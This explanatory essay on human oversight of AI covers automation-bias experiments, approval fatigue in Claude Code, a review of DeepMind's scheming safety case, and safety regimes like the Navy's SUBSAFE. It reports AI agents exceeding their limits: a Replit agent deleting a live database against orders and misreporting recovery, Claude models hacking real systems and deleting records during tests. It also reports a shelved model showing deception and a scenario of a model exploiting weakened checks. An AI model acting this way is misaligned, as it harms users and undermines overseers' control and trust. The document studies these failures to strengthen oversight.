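If it is too expensive to pay overseers enough to keep them attentive, a firm might do better with a less reliable AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) show how this can happen in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an AI and a person both look for the best of several projects. The AI makes the decision and has some chance of finding the best project. The person's work matters only when the AI has found nothing, so a more reliable AI gives the person less reason to work.

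In the simplest case, the person wants what the firm wants and finds the best project with probability 1 − E. The chance that at least one of them finds it is then

E + (1 − E)²

Without the AI, the person works as hard as possible and always succeeds. An AI that succeeds half the time halves the person's effort, and together they succeed only 75% of the time. With an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, they reach 91%, which is still worse than the person alone. Real people sometimes fail on their own, which makes the dip in combined performance smaller, but it still occurs if the unaided person would succeed more than half the time.

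Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, for firms that let the person make the final decision. It recommends projects that the person particularly dislikes, so the person works harder to find an alternative.

A worse AI is a poor choice for most critical tasks. If a hospital replaced an AI that has a 1% error rate with one that has a 10% error rate to keep its staff alert, they would need to catch more than 90% of the errors for the hospital to be better off than with the more accurate AI and no checks. A more practical suggestion, from Knowledge at Wharton, is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know when to pay attention.

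Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This policy works only if the AI is rarely both confident and wrong. It would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado only if the computer had marked its classification as uncertain.

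### Do people check less when the AI is better?

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each had a one-hour contract to review 44 job applications and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested mathematical skills, so each decision had a correct answer. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

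Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, and only the other 32 counted. The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
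|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and followed its recommendations less often. This is good evidence that people relax when they have a better AI. But the recruiters with the weaker AI didn't open significantly more of each application, and the evidence that they made better decisions is weak. Their one-point advantage in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Their advantage is clearer on a ten-point score that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, but even that is only borderline statistically significant.

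Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference in performance would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. He points out that the instructions described the two AIs in slightly different words as well as different numbers, with the company "very pleased" with the 85% AI's choices and only "pleased" with the other's. His main objection is that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who brought its accuracy down to 74%. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI overruled it often enough to get about 15% of their decisions wrong. Paying these recruiters to intervene more might have lowered accuracy further.

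Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, even though both groups could earn a bonus of an extra half-hour's pay. Because every recruiter was offered the same bonus, the experiment can't show what a larger one would have done.

*Automation*, by the psychologist Linda Skitka, reports a larger drop in attention in a flight simulation with 80 students, who took part for course credit. Half of them had an automated aid that told them about events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges never were.

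These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it reported about 81% of events when it reported 94%. So correcting people's beliefs about a machine may not be enough to make them check it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, varied the rewards directly. They start by calculating when effort is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth 2 pence, a rational person will do the work only if it raises their chance of being right by more than about 33 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time by doing the work will therefore accept an answer from an AI that is right only 57% of the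 time. If a correct answer earned 60 pence, the person would do the work for an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

The researchers recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had worked it out themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence if they had worked it out themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

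| Payment | AI answers accepted without trying | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people outperform the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus for all independent answers | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The targeted bonus helped on the photographs that people classify better than the AI, but it also led participants to report more mental strain and get through fewer photographs.

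The bonus for all independent answers failed. In 45% of cases, people in that group chose to work out the answer themselves and then submitted the same answer the AI had given, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, since the AI was often right, but several participants admitted that they had done it for the money. An organisation that measured independence by how often its reviewers declined the AI's answer would have missed this problem.

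The targeted bonus also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong. Reviewers would have no extra reason to examine high-confidence mistakes, which may be the most dangerous kind.

### Making people answer for their mistakes

An employer can also hold reviewers accountable without paying them more, for example by making them justify their decisions. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported benefits among people who saw themselves as accountable. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias.

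Accountability worked less well on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance didn't significantly change it. Pilots already answer to their airlines and to regulators, so answering to a researcher as well may add little. Or the study may have missed a modest effect.

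Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots would probably both feel accountable and check more. Even if it did, an employer may not be able to create the feeling by announcing that staff are accountable. Hiring, training and professional culture might do more, but they take years to work.

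### When trying harder isn't enough

Some errors persist even when people have an enormous incentive to avoid them. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that tested four well-known weaknesses in reasoning, including ignoring how common something is, sticking too close to a number just seen, and accepting the first answer that comes to mind. Depending on their group, students could earn nothing for correct answers, the usual payment for a laboratory experiment, or a hundred times that amount, which was more than a month's income.

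Students facing the very high stakes took 40% longer to respond, so they were evidently trying. But their answers improved only slightly or not at all, and none of the four weaknesses came close to disappearing. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition.

The study didn't involve AI, so it is only indirect evidence about oversight. But like the study's participants, a reviewer who reads an AI's answer before forming their own has just seen a number or a plausible first answer. Higher pay may well make that reviewer read for longer without helping them notice what is wrong. The small improvement in resisting intuition gives a little hope that pay could help when the AI's mistake is obvious to anyone who stops to think.

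*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives more direct evidence. It describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient, from 1 to 10. They did this with no AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting important data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

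When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When its predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of 100% means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they worried more about patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Nurses working without AI easily handled many of the cases where its predictions were most misleading. The notes, which might have helped people spot a bad prediction, made no significant difference when shown with one.

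AI Frontiers attributes this to a change in how nurses think about a case, not to a lack of effort or a decision to leave the judgement to the AI. If that is right, larger rewards would do little. But the researchers didn't vary the rewards, so they can't rule out that more money would have made some participants look harder. The figures also describe the AI's worst predictions, not its average ones, and nearly all the participants were students. Experience may not help much, though, since the researchers report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes.

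The researchers recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, badly and in between, and looking at each kind separately, because an average could hide poor results on the cases where the AI does badly. If a hospital's AI misled nurses in only one case in a hundred, they would do better with it on most days, and the hospital might not discover that the nurses couldn't detect the AI's mistakes.

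### Short experiments and frequent errors

The targeted bonus has the best experimental support of these incentives, but it raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point, in a five-minute task with people recruited online. Accountability reduced errors among students but not among professional pilots. The recruiters were hired for only one hour, whereas a reviewer in a hospital or a software company has to stay attentive for years. Even within that hour, the extra time that the 75% AI prompted the recruiters to spend fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the main task to 8 in the second, though that decline might be due to chance.

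The errors in these experiments were also far more common than the ones that make the contracting paradox expensive. The AIs that Dell'Acqua compared were wrong in 15% and 25% of cases, and the students' flight aid failed to report 6% of events. If a researcher repeated the recruiting experiment with an AI that was wrong once in 10,000 applications, most participants would never see a mistake unless the researcher planted some.

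The rewards in these studies increased effort much more than accuracy. With a bonus, people accepted the AI's answer unexamined on a fifth of the photographs, down from half, but their accuracy rose by only one point. Students who could earn a month's income thought 40% longer and did almost no better. If people who oversee critical tasks respond the same way, even a company with sound incentives could have reviewers who work hard and still miss most of what matters.

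## How AI companies and users loosen or keep checks as trust grows

Anthropic says people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The agent edits files and runs commands, and until August 2026 it asked the user before each of these actions by default. Anthropic publishes data on how people use this check, so outsiders can partly see how its use changes as people come to trust the agent.

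### From approving each step to watching

Users hand over more as they gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how much freedom they give the agent, and jc-aiwiki, an online summary, lists its main figures. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

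CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which reprints Anthropic's findings, describes experienced users as letting Claude run and "intervening only when needed". These users now supervise Claude's work instead of approving each action.

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often because they have turned approvals off, rather than because they watch more closely. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, but a user who has turned approvals off can only interrupt it. Interruptions would therefore rise even if users were no more watchful than before. Some interruptions are also unrelated to danger, as when the user has a better idea halfway through. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

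The rise in unsupervised sessions is also hard to interpret. People with 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. The Greek Courier's reprint of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes Anthropic's caveat that some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them.

The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of agent turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most users could still see what the agent had done soon after it acted.

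Anthropic thinks people give the agent less freedom than it can handle, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, users are delegating too late rather than too early. The Decoder reports that Anthropic points to an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 can do tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate. An agent that fails at half of such tasks may be well worth using, but someone still has to check its work. Newer models can do more, which changes how often a checker will find mistakes, but their work still needs checking.

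### What the approvals were catching

By the summer of 2026, many users seem to have stopped considering approval requests before granting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests and started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

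Some of these rules allowed any command. Many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. In what looks like practical drift, a developer who is tired of approving Python scripts might add such a rule without considering that a script can also delete files or send them to a stranger.

Anthropic's engineers call the problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode uses a second AI system to check each action and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

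Before the change, Anthropic ran what was in effect a large planted-error test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Once per session, it replaced the text of an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. It also gave the same commands to the automated checker.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
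| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker stopped alone. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

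This is much better evidence than the 97% approval rate, which could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. Real developers might check a command more carefully if it could affect their own database. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the checker may do worse on subtle ones. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked the checker with examples built to fool it, the checker missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

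Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence about which mode is safer, since users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the job.

### Drift or good sense

Whether giving up approvals is careless or sensible depends on what replaces them. A user who switches permission checks off has only their own attention as a safeguard, and the agent may run for many minutes while they do something else. A user who moves to auto mode replaces a check that caught about one in seven dangerous commands with one that caught almost nine in ten. Both have stopped approving each step, and a survey of how people use the agent would count both as fully delegating.

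Anthropic gathered its evidence before it changed the default, so the change doesn't look premature for ordinary programming. The company had a commercial interest in the result, because business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But even if real developers were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch well under half of the dangerous commands.

The case for loosening checks is weaker for critical tasks, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice may be right even though the company has shown that people catch few problems, because deliberately reviewing one important change is unlike answering the eightieth approval request of an afternoon. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, but only 3% of individual approval requests. Some plans must be rejected as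 a matter of taste, but the rejections show that people are reading them.

Errors on live systems can be large. At Anthropic, the checker stopped Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and from deleting training jobs using hundreds of chips.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. His requirement for approval was only a written instruction, with no separate checker to enforce it, and the agent had all the access it needed to ignore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate live databases from the ones used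 for development.

### The scenario in the DeepMind review

AI companies use their own models to write code and do safety work, so they could lose their checks in the same way as their customers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) considers how this might happen at Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do that, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

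Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. They looked for routes to severe harm that don't require those abilities, and one begins with what they call organisational drift. A model builds up a good record, so staff give it more autonomy, review less of its work and come to understand less of what it has built. The company's defences weaken, and a later model exploits the weaknesses. This can happen even if the first model is never hostile or deceptive.

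| Step in the scenario | Observed or projected |
|---|---|
| People give a trusted AI more autonomy | Observed among Claude Code users |
| People review its work less carefully | Observed among Claude Code users and testers |
| People lose their understanding of what it has built | Projected |
| A later model exploits the weakened defences | Projected |

The observations come from programmers using a commercial product, and DeepMind's staff may be more careful. The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model. Their scenario is a reason to examine DeepMind's checks, but it isn't evidence that the checks have weakened.

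Accidents that didn't involve AI make the end of the scenario easier to believe. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers use both to show that a single bad change can do severe harm under ordinary oversight, even when nobody is hiding anything.

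A safety case can stop being valid when reviewers become less careful, because a model then needs less stealth to get a harmful change past them. If DeepMind's engineers came to approve 97% of a model's changes out of habit, a model with mediocre stealth could get a harmful one through. Repeating the original tests on the model wouldn't reveal this problem, so DeepMind would have to test its engineers too.

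### A test environment that was open to the internet

People can also rely on a check that was never working. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September it published a fuller assessment and added a fourth incident.

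In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal for such tests and reasonable if the models can't reach anything real. But a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet.

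In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used passwords leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data and deleted records.

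Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been sealed off as intended. It had removed one safeguard because it was counting on another, much as each unit in northern Iraq counted on the others to follow the procedure. But nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the isolation had once worked and people gradually let it lapse, so a mistake explains the incidents better than drift does.

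Several other checks also did less than Anthropic had expected. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of behaviour this bad, partly because they had never included an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch, so a break-in from January went unnoticed until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

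Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have made the same error as the July investigators, because it concluded from the reasoning that Mythos 5 was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

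All this information comes from Anthropic, the company that made the mistakes, although it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents also had gaps, which an outside review found in 2026. OpenAI then extended the monitoring.

### OpenAI shelves a model

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of these companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the whole industry. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Yet within months both companies had slowed down a little on their own.

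In early August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this designation led the company to expand its safety testing and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. An internal rule seems the best explanation for these steps, because OpenAI had a category for dangerous abilities and acted without being certain that Astra belonged in it.

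In September OpenAI went further and scrapped the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users asked for without checking back. Those traits are particularly bad in an agent whose users have stopped approving each step.

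OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The bar might be a written threshold or the judgment of the people who read the test results, though "quite" sounds more like a judgment. Either way, the people who found the problem were able to stop a release, which Barkett and colleagues fear safety testers often can't do.

Incentives probably made it easier for OpenAI to decide not to release the agent. Customers would soon notice an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions, so releasing it would have harmed OpenAI too. A wish to look responsible explains less, because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Internal testing and the judgement of the people who ran it probably deserve most of the credit. The restraint was brief, since OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

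### Anthropic delays a training run

When OpenAI paused some model work on 18 August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that two weeks later Anthropic had also paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The first three incidents had been public since July, so Anthropic may have changed its mind partly because of OpenAI's pause or the fourth incident, which it discovered in August.

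On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that make it work. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects including alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

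*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the pause postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). By this estimate, at least nine-tenths of the six weeks does not delay those capabilities, because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

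A second measure may do more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results don't confirm each other.

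These figures measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, so they leave out the value of what Anthropic does with the time. If 100 engineers spend six weeks making the model much harder to steal, the delay could be worth a lot even if the next breakthrough comes only two days later. The estimates do suggest that the delay slows Anthropic's long-term research only a little, which makes it weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. But starting to sell the next model six weeks later could still have a high commercial cost.

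Individual judgement fits this decision best of the three explanations. Amodei says that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it could then meet. The leadership delayed because of a rule it had just set, rather than an older one, and the same people could relax the standard in January.

### When restraint is good for business

If competition rewards haste, the two companies behind these decisions held back without sound incentives, which counts against even the modest claim that such incentives are necessary. Amodei would dispute that competition rewards haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and rivals copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies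 then almost always become more interested in the practice.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, though one morning's trading proves little. Fortune had already observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

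So the companies' incentives may favour some restraint, until it starts to lose them business. They also favour restraint that people can see. Newspapers report a delayed training run, but nobody outside Anthropic would have praised it for checking that a test environment was cut off from the internet. The delay would face a harder test if a rival released a clearly better model before January, because Anthropic would then have a strong commercial reason to start early.

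## Which oversight structures hold up as AI becomes more trusted

A company that delays its own training run can later decide to go ahead. Other industries have built safeguards meant to outlast the people who set them up, and a few have lasted for decades. Such safeguards are hard to maintain for AI because every improvement makes its errors rarer, which gives people another reason to stop looking for them.

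Four questions help in comparing oversight structures: whether a structure still works when errors are rare, whether it depends on the judgement of people who already trust the AI, whether people can tell when it is decaying, and how much it costs, since expensive safeguards are tempting to cut.

| Structure | Works when errors are rare? | Depends on people who trust the system? | Shows its own decay? | Main cost | Tested with AI? |
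|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety authority | Yes | Less than most | Only if someone audits it | Delay | No |
| Interlock that requires consent | Only if requests are few | Yes | Partly, through its logs | Interruptions | Yes |
| Planted-error test | Yes | Only in the choice of errors | Yes | Staff time and some risk | Once on a large scale |
| Permission in stages | Only with large samples | Not if outcomes decide | Yes, while testing continues | Slower adoption | Yes |
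| Blame-free reporting and independent investigation | Yes, through near misses | Yes, someone must notice | Poorly | Less punishment | Barely |
| Outside audit | If auditors run tests | Less, if the firm doesn't pay them | Not by itself | Fees and access | Barely |

### A separate safety authority: the Navy's submarines

On 10 April 1963 the US nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the work didn't delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. That rate suggested the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints, but the Navy let it sail. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), one or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room.

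Within two months the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only what keeps water out and lets a submarine surface in an emergency. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who analysed the Black Hawk shootdown, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that this narrow focus makes the programme's strictness easier to accept.

SUBSAFE divides power among three offices. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office audits both. A submarine gets its certificate only if there is "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements and tests that someone else can verify.

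By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Other counts differ slightly because it is unclear how to treat submarines that sank in shipyards or later returned to service, as Cox explains in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (2018). The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since 1963.

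The comparison overstates the programme's effect, because submarines were already getting safer. Only three of the losses before the programme came after the Second World War, or one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy would have expected about eight losses between 1963 and 2010, and it had one. The chance of so few would have been well under 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Better technology may still explain part of the improvement.

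The one loss was the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It had no SUBSAFE certificate because the Navy had put off the required inspections to get it back to sea sooner. The most likely cause of the sinking was one of the submarine's own torpedoes, and Sullivan thinks SUBSAFE would not have prevented it. The episode is better evidence of how easily a senior officer could set the safety rules aside, four years after the Navy wrote them, than of what happens to a submarine without SUBSAFE. A fairer test came in 2005, when the San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on. One sailor died, but the hull held and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

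SUBSAFE works well even though accidents are rare, because its inspectors look for bad joints and missing records, which are far more common than sinkings. But the programme still decayed. Reviews that began in 1984 found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals rather than requirements. Auditors had been inspecting individual submarines but not the shipyards or headquarters. After 1986 they audited every level every two years, and field staff could evaluate headquarters.

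Even these audits missed a long fraud. For 32 years, until 2017, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel parts for 30 submarines, according to the Justice Department's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The Justice Department's *Former metallurgist lab director pleads guilty to major fraud on USA* reports that a lab employee discovered the altered records. The Navy then spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts, according to Fox News. A system that requires records is vulnerable to false ones, and auditors might have caught this fraud years earlier by retesting a few pieces of steel.

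SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, relies on incentives in one respect, by giving the power to say no to people who aren't responsible for the schedule and so gain little by giving way. But the programme doesn't penalise them if a submarine is lost, and it works only while admirals back the safety office against programme managers who complain. An AI company could give a safety team the same power to block a release, but it would take years to find out whether the team still used that power after a long run of good models.

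### When the manufacturer does the checking: Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying a new design, because they know the aircraft best and the FAA has limited staff. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators blamed new flight-control software that was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

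The FAA had intended to delegate familiar or low-risk work and keep new and safety-critical designs for itself. The committee concluded that the FAA gave Boeing tasks it should have kept. The employees who carried them out had to represent the FAA while working for Boeing, and 39% of them reported "undue pressure" in a 2016 company survey. Some raised safety concerns inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required it. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

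The committee attributes part of the complacency to a strong safety record. US airlines had one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, but that record reflected older designs and provided little evidence about the safety of the new software.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and looked only at Boeing. Heavy delegation was normal elsewhere too. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, so delegation on this scale does not usually end in disaster. Private shipyards also certify their own work under SUBSAFE, but the Navy's safety office then audits it, and the Navy seems to have been better at auditing than the FAA.

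Weak penalties may have contributed. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle earlier safety cases. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the years when most of the violations happened. But Boeing stood to lose far more from a crash than from any likely fine, and even that risk did not prevent the crashes. The structure was weak because the people best placed to warn the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers.

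### Interlocks and routine consent

Some interlocks don't require anyone's judgement. American regulators once tried to ban power presses that made workers put their hands under the ram, but gave up after manufacturers protested that the change would cost too much. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that one company later made the change anyway, expecting to lose output, and its production rose by 5 to 15%. This shows that a firm can overestimate what a safeguard will cost, though one company's experience doesn't prove that safety is profitable in general.

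Such a simple solution is rarely available for AI systems. More often the interlock requires a person's consent, as Patriot's Weapon Safe does, and people can get into the habit of giving it. This has happened with Claude Code's approval requests, which are the best evidence from AI systems on human consent. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands, its testers approved most of them.

The obvious way to get each request more attention is to have AI agents ask for approval less often. An engineer with two hours a day for approvals can spend 12 seconds on each of 600 requests, or ten minutes on each if the agent asks only about the 12 irreversible actions. Claude Code users already seem to take weightier requests more seriously, since they reject a much larger share of the agent's plans than of its individual actions.

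Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests deciding which actions need consent by considering how much harm each could do, whether people can reverse it, how quickly someone must act, how easily they can verify the result, and whether an attacker might be interfering. By these criteria, an AI needs consent to delete a customer database but not to rename a file in a test folder. Very urgent actions are the hardest cases because there may be no time to ask.

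An interlock's log can show that people are approving requests faster than they could read them, but not whether their decisions are right. Interlocks depend on incentives mainly to stay in use, since users can often switch them off, as many did in Claude Code.

### Planted errors at airports and in hospitals

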